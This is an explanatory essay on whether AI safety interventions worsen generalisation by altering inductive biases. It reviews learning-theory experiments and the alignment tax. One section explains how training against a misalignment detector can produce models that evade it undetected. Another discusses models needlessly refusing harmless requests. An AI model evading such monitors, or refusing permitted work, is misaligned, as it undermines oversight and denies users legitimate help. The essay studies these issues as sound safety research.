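# Whether safety interventions make AI models generalise worse by changing their inductive biases

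## What inductive biases are and why test performance depends on them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error of its outputs, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on new inputs. An inductive bias is any tendency of a training procedure to produce some of these equally good fits rather than others.

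Inductive biases matter to AI safety because safety interventions may change them. A safety intervention is any change to a model's design, data or training that is meant to make the model safer or easier to understand. According to one argument in the field, such interventions are therefore likely to make models worse at their ordinary tasks, by enough that leading developers would not adopt them. Whether this argument is right depends first on why trained networks work on new inputs at all.

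### Training loss, test loss and generalisation

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is on an example. Its average over the training examples is the training loss; its average over examples held back from training is the test loss. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, set out the formal version for classification, where a model h assigns labels to inputs. Let S be the training sample, and let D be the unknown distribution from which the training examples and all later ones come. Then:

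- L_S(h) is the share of examples in S that h labels wrongly;
- L_D(h) is the probability that h labels a fresh example from D wrongly.

L_D(h) cannot be computed exactly because D is unknown, so the test loss is used as an estimate. The generalisation gap is the difference between L_D(h) and the training loss. Learning theorists often say that a model generalises well when this gap is small, but a model that is wrong half the time on both training and new examples also has no gap. Developers care about test performance itself, which is the loss or accuracy on held-out data from D. A low test loss does not guarantee good out-of-distribution behaviour, which is what the model does on inputs unlike its training data.

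### Several curves through the same points

Take three data points: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The straight line y = x passes through all of them. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at each of the three points. The training loss is zero for the whole family. At x = 3 the curves part company: the line gives 3, the curve with c = 1 gives 9, and the curve with c = −1 gives −3. A fourth measurement would eliminate most of the family, but one could then multiply in a factor (x − 3) and begin again.

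A procedure that returns a single answer must therefore have some way of choosing it, whether or not anyone designed that way of choosing, and the test loss depends on how well it suits the process that generated the data. A preference for small c does well if the true relation is the line, but gives a bad forecast at x = 3 if the true relation is the cubic with c = 1. The "no free lunch" theorems, which Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, show more generally that every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution.

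### The random-label experiment

The classical explanation of generalisation focused on capacity, the range of functions that a kind of model can represent. If a kind of model is too limited to fit arbitrary data, a good fit to the training set is evidence of a real pattern, and theorems bound the generalisation gap in terms of capacity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether capacity could explain generalisation in neural networks. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one, then trained ordinary image networks on it without retuning anything.

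The networks memorised the random labels. A small Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but 85.75% in testing. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

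The small Inception network had the same capacity in both runs, but the gap between its training and test accuracy was about 14 points with real labels and 90 with random ones. Capacity alone therefore cannot explain why it generalised on real labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems are still correct, but don't explain this result because these networks don't meet their conditions. That leaves the question of which perfect fit to the training data a network learns, and most work since has tried to find out what determines this.

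### Where a network's biases come from

Architecture, explicit regularisers, data, initial weights and optimiser all contribute, in very unequal amounts.

A network's architecture is its fixed plan. Inception is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it treats a cat in the corner much like a cat in the middle. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain network of fully connected layers with slightly more weights, 1.74 million. Both networks fitted the true training labels perfectly, but the fully connected one scored 52.39% on test images, about 33 points below Inception under the same conditions.

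An explicit regulariser is a term or rule that a developer adds to training to favour solutions with a chosen property. The most common is weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the same experiments, weight decay raised the test accuracy of another network, AlexNet, from 76.07% to 77.36%, but slightly lowered that of Inception with cropped images, from 89.31% to 89.05%. Weight decay can therefore help, but it is hardly the reason these networks work. Removing regularisers can do more harm on harder data. On ImageNet, switching off every explicit regulariser, including data augmentation, lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

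Training data can also carry a bias, as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples, shows. Random cropping favours functions that give the same answer wherever the object is in the frame, and it raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%. There is less evidence on the effect of data order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares language models trained on text in random order with models trained on three orderings by linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of training phases. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the differences shrank as model size increased. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing only the order did not alter the broad course of training, though it perhaps had a slightly larger effect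 than changing the random initial weights. Both papers track the course of training, so they don't establish how much order changes the function a model finally learns.

The scale of a model's initial weights can greatly affect how it handles inputs it hasn't seen. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on sequences in which certain symbols stand for arithmetic operations. Symbol 3 means "subtract 2" and symbol 4 means "subtract 8", so the pair (3, 4) should subtract 10. The researchers deliberately labelled that pair as subtracting 6, labelled 14 other pairs correctly, and left the pair (4, 3) out of training. Both subtracting 10 and subtracting 6 on (4, 3) are consistent with the training data. Models with small initial weights composed the two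 operations and subtracted 10, while models with larger initial weights copied the mirror-image pair and subtracted 6.

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, found a related pattern when they trained models on a mix of an addition task and arbitrary pairings that could only be memorised. Models with small initial weights learned the addition rule first and applied it to unseen combinations. Models with large initial weights learned both tasks at the same pace, and their loss on unseen combinations hardly changed.

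The last factor is the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes of the weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives the example of a linear model with six weights and four training examples. Each example has one private feature, and all four share another. Putting a weight of 1 on each private feature and 0 on the shared one fits the data perfectly, but predicts 0 for a fifth example whose correct answer is −1. Gradient descent, the basic optimiser, averages the corrections for the individual examples. All four corrections move the shared weight in the same direction, so it grows four times as fast as any private weight. If the weights start at zero, the shared weight ends at 0.8 and the four private weights at 0.2, and the model predicts −0.8 for the fifth example. Chatterjee and Zielinski think the same mechanism explains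 generalisation in deep networks.

Changing the optimiser changes a network's inductive biases, and this can alter the function it learns while barely affecting its test loss. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the volatility of American shares, using three optimisers with identical initial weights and data order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, changing the optimiser moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than rerunning either optimiser did. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. Similar test losses are easy to get on this task, because share prices are noisy and simple linear forecasts did about as well as the networks. Cortesi and colleagues contrast this with vision and language, where the optimiser often affects test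 performance.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers, who have so far prioritised speed, should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examine an optimiser that has spread quickly because it trains models fast. In the simplified networks they analyse, Muon lacks gradient descent's tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones, and their experiments suggest that it may be more prone to rely on spurious features.

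### Hard and soft biases

A hard bias rules solutions out. A soft bias only makes them less preferred, so that enough data can overrule it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, builds an account of generalisation on this distinction. The convolutional network is the standard hard case: start from a fully connected network, delete most of the weights and force the rest to be shared across positions. For the soft case Wilson takes a polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, and trains it to minimise

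misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1,

so that each higher power of x costs more than the one below.

For the three points above, setting γ = 10 gives the straight line a penalty of 10 and the curve with c = 1 a penalty of 1,990. The exact fit with the lowest penalty in that family has c at about −0.01 and predicts 2.94 at x = 3, so it is practically a straight line. If the true relation is instead the cubic, the line's misfit grows as measurements accumulate until it outweighs the penalty, and the cubic is selected. In Wilson's comparison, on three problems and over a range of training-set sizes, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one.

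Wilson concludes that a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions can generalise well, and that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The penalised polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly and still recover structure from data that has it, as Zhang and colleagues found with neural networks. On this view, neural networks are less unusual than the random-label experiment suggested.

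In support Wilson offers a bound that is decades old. Give every possible model h a prior weight P(h), fixed before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every model satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ]

when errors count as 0 or 1 and "test error" means the true risk L_D(h). The number of possible models appears nowhere. What counts is how much prior weight the chosen one had, and if P favours models with short descriptions, the compressed file size of the trained network supplies the figure. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most about 8 points above its training error. At 10,000 bits the allowance is 26 points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes needs about 166,000 bits,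 at which the allowance passes 100 points and the guarantee is empty. So the bound separates real labels from random ones, which capacity could not do. Using a refined version known as a PAC-Bayes bound, researchers whom Wilson cites guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of weights.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this does not yet explain why preferring simple models works. The bound holds for any P, but it is informative only if some model that P weighted highly fits the data well, which is an assumption about the data. Simplicity also depends on the language of description. Wilson answers that changing the language changes a description's length by at most the size of a translation program, typically some kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of training data. It is not negligible for 50,000 images, where by the figures above little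 more than one kilobyte accounts for 26 points of the bound. To support the assumption about the data, Wilson can only appeal to evidence that real-world data and trained networks both tend towards short descriptions.

The objection seems right, and it applies directly to safety interventions. If a bias helps because it matches regularities in the data, changing it does harm only to the extent that the match gets worse. It also matters which biases contribute most to generalisation. Wilson argues that the optimiser's biases are dispensable, citing networks that generalised respectably without the usual optimiser, and attributes generalisation mostly to the number of good solutions in large networks. Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute it mostly to gradient descent.

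### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and interpretability

Most of the systems at issue are large language models. In pretraining, developers train these models to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions. Pretraining is itself a source of inductive bias, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and reaches solutions close to them more easily than distant ones.

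In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs without being given correct answers to copy, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Interpretability is the study of what a trained network's internal activity represents and how that activity leads to its outputs. Studying a finished model this way does not change its training, and therefore does not change its inductive biases. However, a developer can also reward a network during training for being easy to understand, and that reward is a regulariser.

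## The argument, premise by premise

Connall Garrod made the argument in July 2022 in *How Interpretability Can Be Impactful*, a post that surveys ways interpretability might reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. One way is to understand the training process. A month earlier, Hubinger (2022) had named this goal "training process transparency" in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. It means knowing when and why particular features of a model emerge during training.

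The initial weights, the design, the data and the inductive biases together determine which model comes out of training. Garrod therefore proposes inspecting intermediate models, which might let researchers trace an unsafe property back to its cause. For example, they might find that a bias towards simple solutions makes a model more likely to become a mesa-optimiser, which is a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, possibly not the one its developers intended. They could then adjust the bias and avoid the unsafe model.

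Garrod raises two difficulties straight away. Researchers know little about the inductive biases of gradient descent. And those biases are much of why models do so well on test data, so changing them seems likely to make test performance "crater". The post gives no further argument for this second point, which takes up a single sentence. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Test performance depends on the inductive biases of training.
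2. The safety intervention changes those same biases.
3. A change made for the sake of safety is unlikely to preserve what made the biases helpful.
4. Leading developers will not accept the resulting loss of performance.

If all four premises are true, leading developers will probably not adopt the intervention. Garrod states the first outright and leaves the second and third implicit. The fourth comes from elsewhere in the post, where Garrod requires that leading institutions be willing to consider a proposal.

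### What would make each premise true

Every training procedure has some bias, but premise 1 is true only if training could easily have reached other solutions that fit the data equally well and do much worse on the test. Zhang and colleagues' convolutional and fully connected networks meet this condition, with a 33-point gap in test accuracy between them. So the premise is true of the biases taken together, but not of each one, since weight decay made little difference to the same kind of network.

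This matters for premise 2, where "those same biases" has to mean the ones that performance depends on. Garrod's wording makes it easy to move from "the biases matter" to "any change of bias matters", which doesn't follow. When Cortesi and colleagues swapped optimisers on their share-price task, the networks' predictions changed but the size of their errors hardly did. However, the bias in Garrod's example may well matter a great deal. The example is a developer who tries to avoid mesa-optimisers by weakening the preference for simple solutions, which is central to Wilson's account of generalisation.

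The case for premise 3 is that developers kept the architectures, optimisers and regularisers that gave low test loss, so a change made for some other reason is more likely to raise the loss than lower it. The increase may be small, though. Suppose that test loss varies smoothly with some adjustable setting, and that developers have already found the best value. Moving the setting by a small amount ε then raises the loss by about ½kε², where k measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, so halving the change quarters the increase. Performance would fall sharply only if the change were large or the curve very steep.

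The change would also be targeted, since Garrod proposes finding the particular bias behind an unsafe property and adjusting it. Premise 3 is true if that bias also produces good generalisation, but if the two have separate sources, developers can remove the unsafe property and keep the good generalisation. Finding out which is the case requires knowledge of inductive biases that Garrod says researchers lack.

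Garrod suggests two ways of getting that knowledge. If interpretability tools needed very little compute, researchers could train many models with different biases and compare what emerged. If researchers already understood the biases better, they would need fewer such runs. Garrod expects that the tools would need to use little compute in either case, because researchers would run them throughout training, over many runs. Garrod also says that some dangerous properties may appear only in models close to human-level general intelligence, too late for anyone to study how they arise, and neither approach addresses this problem.

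In a footnote to the first remedy, Garrod explains that developers can vary the biases by changing their design choices, for example by adding different regularisers. The optimiser's core biases would remain, but Garrod does not see this as a problem as long as the other settings can be adjusted. The footnote weakens the objection it accompanies. If the optimiser is the main source of good performance, as Chatterjee and Zielinski believe, then adjusting the regularisers leaves that source alone. It may also leave alone whatever made the model unsafe. If Wilson is right that the optimiser is dispensable, the survival of its biases is less reassuring.

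Premise 4 is more about markets than networks. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) that if a model loses a capability customers care about, they will move to a competitor whose model still has it. Companies in a competitive market therefore can't accept much loss unless someone enforces common safety standards. Even a company without competitors would have a less valuable product. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise predicts that developers will favour safety techniques that are simple to implement and reduce general ability only slightly. The premise is therefore true only if the loss is large enough for customers to notice and rivals can avoid it. Leike makes an exception for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to win customers.

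### Which interpretability tools change the biases

Hubinger distinguishes three ways to get a model people can understand. With inspection, researchers apply tools to a model without influencing its training. With training-enforced interpretability, they reward or constrain the model during training to make it easier to understand. With architectural interpretability, they design the network to be understandable from the start.

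Premise 2 is false of inspection, which does not change a model's inductive biases. For example, researchers examined the 64 features in the first layer of an Inception network and judged that 28 were Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. This did not change the network. *Transparency Trichotomy*, which assesses the three kinds in turn, uses the example to show how much human labour inspection takes.

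Garrod's proposal also relies on inspection tools, and the biases change only when developers act on what they find. *Three ways interpretability could be impactful* makes a similar distinction by comparing interpretability's uses to those of data in machine learning. Researchers can examine a finished model for faults, as with a test set; learn which training methods work, as with a validation set; or train on the tool's output, as with a training set. Learning which methods work doesn't affect the model under study, but it can change the biases of the next one.

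Audits complicate this a little. Suppose a developer tests each finished model, discards those that fail, and trains again. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 runs, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the loss function, and the test is easy to circumvent, the post estimates that the chance of getting an aligned model stays at about 10%, because training turns detectably misaligned models into undetectably misaligned ones.

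Each run in the audited process keeps its ordinary biases, but the process as a whole is more likely to produce some solutions than others. Test performance suffers only if the models that pass the audit tend to be the weaker ones. Garrod thinks this is possible, since an audit might exclude the best-performing aligned models. The damage is limited, however, because every model that passes came from ordinary training. In the example, 18% of models pass, so at worst they are the bottom 18%. If accuracy were normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of half a point, those models would average about 0.7 points below the mean. The spread could be wider if the runs used very different training methods, as they do in the post. The more obvious drawback is that most runs are discarded, and a developer would need between five and six attempts, on average, to get one pass.

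That expense is one reason to train on the test after all. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the example, points out that the odds that a passing model is aligned are the product of two numbers:

odds after passing = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

In the example, this is 9 × 1/9, or even odds. Training on the test might let every model pass, which would reduce the 9 to 1. But if that training made more than half of all models aligned, the developer would still get a higher share of aligned models, and without discarding any runs. Developers can therefore have good reasons to use a tool in training, and premise 2 applies once they do.

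Training-enforced interpretability changes a model's inductive biases by design. *Transparency Trichotomy* describes it as regularising a network to make it more interpretable, and says it should scale well if the reward for being understandable takes little compute to calculate. Interest in using interpretability tools in training has grown. Goodfire, an interpretability company, plans to use them to shape what a model learns from each data point, an approach it calls *intentional design*. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defends such research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), but regards it as a long-term bet because the methods would be very awkward to fit into the way developers now train their largest models.

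Architectural interpretability also changes the biases, and often imposes hard ones. A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, can't represent everything that a large neural network can. *Transparency Trichotomy* found no transparent architecture that could compete with ordinary networks, and expected that a design which gave solid understanding would be much less capable. Garrod agrees that relying on architecture alone would probably harm performance too much.

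Yet premise 3 need not be true of MuZero, one of the examples in *Transparency Trichotomy*, even though premise 2 is. MuZero is a game-playing system that combines neural networks with an explicit search through possible moves, and people can follow part of that search. Splitting a problem up like this hurts performance if the split is poor, but helps if the split is good and a network would struggle to discover it unaided.

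### The alignment tax and its separate causes

Researchers usually call the cost of safety the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. The cost can be developer time, computing power or lost performance. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term. Leike divides the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release.

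Most experiments measure only the total loss in performance. *SAVeR²* (2026), for instance, defines the safety tax on a reasoning model as the drop in its reasoning performance after safety training. This number is useful to someone choosing between products, but it doesn't show why performance fell. It can also make a method that achieves little safety look good. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, therefore proposes measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety level.

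Only part of any such total, and perhaps none of it, comes from inductive biases. That part is the rise in test loss that occurs because training now favours a worse solution among those that fit the training data equally well. One could isolate it by training two models of the same size on the same data, one with the intervention and one without, until both have the same training loss. If the model with the intervention has a higher test loss, its biases have become less suitable for the task. At least five other kinds of performance loss can look similar in a before-and-after comparison.

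**The running cost of tools.** Inspecting a model takes computing power and staff time. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that external guards, which check a model's answers for unsafe content, add delay and complexity. One can identify these burdens by switching the tool off, which removes them and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Any harm from changed inductive biases would remain, because it is in the model's weights.

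**Needless refusals.** A model may decline a harmless request that it could have handled. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with restrictions that also hindered some legitimate uses. Rivals with fewer restrictions spread more widely, though Leike warns that they differed in other ways too. A benchmark that counts refusals as wrong answers makes this look like lost ability, but a model with worse inductive biases would attempt the questions and get more of them wrong. The remedy is to count refusals separately and then rephrase the refused questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends careful prompting or giving the model a few worked examples. If the ability comes back, training has suppressed it without erasing it.

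Refusals may account for much of the measured loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews evidence that some safety training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge or reasoning. But the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety training always leaves reasoning intact.

**Forgetting.** Developers usually add safety training after pretraining, and the new updates can overwrite weights that older abilities relied on. Forgetting raises the loss even on old training examples that the model used to predict well, whereas a change in inductive bias alone would not. If forgetting is the cause, mixing old data back into training should restore the ability. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, its scores fell on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. Leike reports that adding pretraining data removed most of the drop,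 but not all. Forgetting is a natural explanation for the part that came back.

One can also try to prevent forgetting directly. Sun and colleagues estimate which changes to the weights would affect a small sample of general tasks, and remove that component from each safety update. If g is the update and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions to protect, the model receives

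g − U(Uᵀg)

In tests on two open models, this gave a better balance of safety and general ability than ordinary fine-tuning. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related projection during reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that forgetting is one cause of the tax. Sun and colleagues list other causes, including badly calibrated refusals, poorly specified objectives and optimiser settings.

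**Lost capacity or compute.** An intervention may occupy part of the network or use compute that would otherwise have gone into longer training. The model then behaves like an ordinary model that is smaller or less trained, with higher loss on both training and test data. Enlarging it or training it for longer corrects this. Developers can estimate the size of the effect from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its compute, size or data.

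This effect is harder to separate from a change of inductive bias in pretraining. Language models see much of their pretraining text only once, so their training loss on that text also measures how well they generalise to new text. Training loss and test loss therefore fall together, and a worse inductive bias looks like slower learning, much as a shortage of compute does. Researchers could tell the two apart by training both models repeatedly on a fixed set of text until they fit it equally well, then comparing them on held-out text.

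**Conflicting objectives.** Sometimes the safety objective and the ordinary task require different outputs on the same input, so no model could do as well as possible on both. When a safety intervention worsens generalisation by changing inductive biases, a model that does well on both exists, but training has failed to find it. Producing one such model would rule out a conflict.

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) explains conflict between safety and capabilities geometrically, assuming that a model represents each as a direction in a vector space. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the unit-length safety direction's projection onto the space spanned by the capability directions. With one capability at 60 degrees to safety, τ is cos² 60°, or 0.25. Developers can then obtain √(1 − 0.25), about 87%, of the greatest possible safety gain without affecting the capability.

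Young then splits the rate into two parts. With m′ capabilities that have no real connection to safety, and ignoring smaller terms,

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

The first part, τ₀, reflects a real overlap in the data, and a larger model does not remove it. The second part arises because a small model has to crowd unrelated concepts together. With 100 unrelated capabilities, it is about 0.024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and half that in a model twice as wide. Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against model size. A tax that levels off indicates conflict, while one that keeps falling indicates crowding, which is a form of lost capacity.

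There is some evidence that the tax falls as models grow. In earlier work that Canale summarises, models with fewer than about ten billion weights lost some ability when trained on human feedback, but models with 13 and 52 billion improved on the same kind of evaluation. That is hard to reconcile with an unavoidable conflict on those tasks. It doesn't show that crowding caused the smaller models' losses, because larger models may also forget less. Harm from changed inductive biases might also shrink with size, so Young's plot cannot separate it from crowding. Adding ordinary training data at a fixed model size would be more informative about biases, because enough data can override a soft bias but cannot remove a real conflict.

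A conflict score measured before safety training can help predict how much general ability a model will lose, but it doesn't show why. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global (2026)* sorts safety-training examples into four groups by how strongly they appear to conflict with general usefulness inside the model, then trains on each group separately. Training on the higher-scoring groups caused greater losses on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Forgetting could produce the same pattern if the high-scoring examples overwrote more of what the model had already learned. Repeating the experiment with earlier training data mixed in would show how much of the loss was permanent.

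## Whether good generalisation survives a change of inductive bias

Premise 1 is that test performance depends on the inductive biases of training. The 33-point gap between a convolutional and a fully connected network supports it, but those networks differ in their whole design. A more controlled test is to keep the architecture and data the same, break or replace some other bias, and measure test accuracy. The main experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2021 and used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on how much of the useful bias comes from the architecture alone.

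Most of these experiments involve stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD computes each weight update from a small random batch of perhaps 128 images, whereas full-batch gradient descent uses the entire training set. SGD therefore makes hundreds of noisier updates in one pass over the data. A common view at the time was that this noise steers networks towards simple solutions, which generalise.

### Starting from memorised random labels

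Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tested that view in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* by starting SGD from a bad initialisation. They made copies of every training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy, and labelled each copy at random. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then continued training it on the original images with their true labels.

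In a toy example with two well-separated clusters of 50 points, a small network with ordinary initial weights learns a boundary roughly midway between them. A network that has first memorised random labels starts with a tangled boundary, and SGD adjusts it only until every training point is on the correct side. The final boundary is still tangled and runs very close to some of the points, so a new point can easily fall on the wrong side.

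Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with four convolutional networks on four image datasets. The table shows the average test accuracy of one of these networks, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. "Plain SGD" means SGD without weight decay, data augmentation or momentum. Momentum carries part of each update into the next.

| Training on the true labels | Ordinary start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
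| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

In every row, both networks classified at least 99.99% of the training images correctly. Yet with the same architecture, the same data and plain SGD as the optimiser, the two networks differed by 29 points on test images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the drop reached 40 points. This confirms premise 1, and the harmful bias came from the initial weights. After the random-label start, plain SGD moved ResNet-18's weights by only about a fifth of their final size, compared with 95% from an ordinary start. The weights moved so little because there was a near-perfect fit close to where they started.

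The lower rows show that any one of the three additions repaired most of the damage, and any two brought the network to within 0.7 points of its counterpart with an ordinary start. Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisers do more than choose between solutions that already fit the data. A penalty on large weights, for example, pushes training away from a bad starting point long before the network has fitted the true labels.

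Premise 1 is therefore true of bare training, but developers ordinarily train with several overlapping biases, and one can make up for damage to another. Some of these biases matter more than others. From an ordinary start, removing momentum from the full set lowered performance by 0.6 points, removing weight decay lowered it by 1.9, and removing data augmentation lowered it by 6.3. The harm a safety intervention did to generalisation would depend on which of these biases it disturbed and what remained to compensate.

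### Escaping a bad solution with label noise

A network that has already converged to a bad solution is harder to fix. If it fits every training example perfectly, it has no errors left to correct, so further SGD doesn't change the weights. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) started from two such solutions in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, both ResNet-18 networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one from full-batch gradient descent scored 76% on test images, and the one from Liu and colleagues' random-label method scored 48%.

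They then continued training with SGD, without data augmentation or weight decay, but randomly flipped each label with probability 0.2, choosing new flips at each step. The 76% network reached the level that ordinary SGD had reached from a random start, and the 48% network came within one point of it.

It may seem odd that wrong labels helped here after doing so much harm in the earlier experiment. The difference is that Liu and colleagues' wrong labels were fixed, so a network could memorise them. Labels that change at every step can't be memorised, and their effect is to keep jolting the weights. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, SGD with label noise heads towards a point where the following regularised loss is level:

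L(θ) + λR(θ), with λ = ησ²/B

Here θ is the weights, L the training loss, η the learning rate (the size of each step), σ² the strength of the label noise and B the batch size. When the learning rate is small, R is about a quarter of the total curvature of the loss at θ. Flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, therefore have a lower penalty than sharp ones. The noise acts as a regulariser even though the training loss has no explicit penalty term.

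The formula also shows that a developer can easily change an inductive bias without meaning to. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles λ, and momentum at its usual setting of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Developers often adjust all three to speed up training. The theorem is about flatness and doesn't guarantee better test accuracy, but in the experiments accuracy closely tracked flatness.

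### Replacing the randomness of SGD

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues removed the inductive bias that comes from batch noise and tried to replace it with another. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all 50,000 images in every update. With the same settings, it reached 75.42% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 95.70% for ordinary SGD.

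Poor optimisation caused most of this gap, although the gap resembles the collapse that Garrod predicted. The full-batch run was unstable and made only 300 updates, against 117,000 for SGD. Training for ten times as many passes raised accuracy to 87.36%. Capping the size of each update, known as gradient clipping, raised it to 93.85% and brought the training loss to about the same level as SGD's. The remaining gap was less than two of the original 20 points, and only that much can count as the effect of a changed inductive bias.

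To close it, the researchers drew on earlier theory about what batch noise does. SGD with small batches behaves approximately as if it were minimising the training loss plus

(η/4) × the average over batches of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖²

where ∇L_B is the gradient of the loss on one batch, meaning the direction and strength with which that batch pulls on the weights. At some solutions the pulls of different batches cancel out overall but are individually strong, and the penalty counts against these. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, computed it over fixed blocks of images, and doubled the learning rate. Accuracy rose to 95.68%, level with SGD. When they added the same term to ordinary SGD, it made no significant difference, as one would expect if the noise was already doing the same job.

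The method worked on four other networks with little or no retuning, and its results were within half a percentage point of SGD's in either direction. Random data augmentation was not essential either. With a fixed training set of ten altered copies of each image instead, full-batch descent scored 95.11% and SGD 95.20%.

Geiping and colleagues' work has two lessons for safety interventions. First, a before-and-after comparison with unchanged settings can greatly exaggerate the harm. Years of tuning had fitted the standard settings to small-batch SGD, so anything new starts at a disadvantage under them. A safety intervention would face the same disadvantage if it were tested under settings that developers had optimised without it. Second, a replacement bias can preserve accuracy but require much more computation. Full-batch training needed ten times as many passes over the data, and the penalty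 at least doubled the work in each pass. Geiping and colleagues don't recommend this method for practical use.

They could also write down a good substitute because theorists had already worked out roughly what the old bias favoured. No such description exists for many safety interventions, so Garrod's complaint about how little researchers know applies here too.

### A proof that full-batch descent can do worse

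*SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021), published the same year, proves a theorem that seems to contradict this result. It studies convex problems, in which the loss for each example is bowl-shaped and has no separate valleys to get stuck in. SGD, using a fresh example for each update, needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best possible test loss. Full-batch descent can need a number proportional to 1/ε⁴. If ε is 0.1, that is 100 updates against 10,000, ignoring constants. With only as many updates as SGD, full-batch descent can fit the training data well and still have a large test loss.

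The proof constructs a problem on which this happens. Each example carries a random string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each weight. Moving a weight away from zero in a certain direction adds to the loss only on examples that have a one in that weight's position. With n training examples, the chance that all of them have a zero in a given position is 1 in 2ⁿ, so if there are enough weights, this will happen for many of them. Other terms in the loss push full-batch descent to move exactly these weights, one after another. Moving them does not raise the training loss, but it raises the test loss, because a new example has a one in about half of those positions. Penalising large weights does not prevent this.

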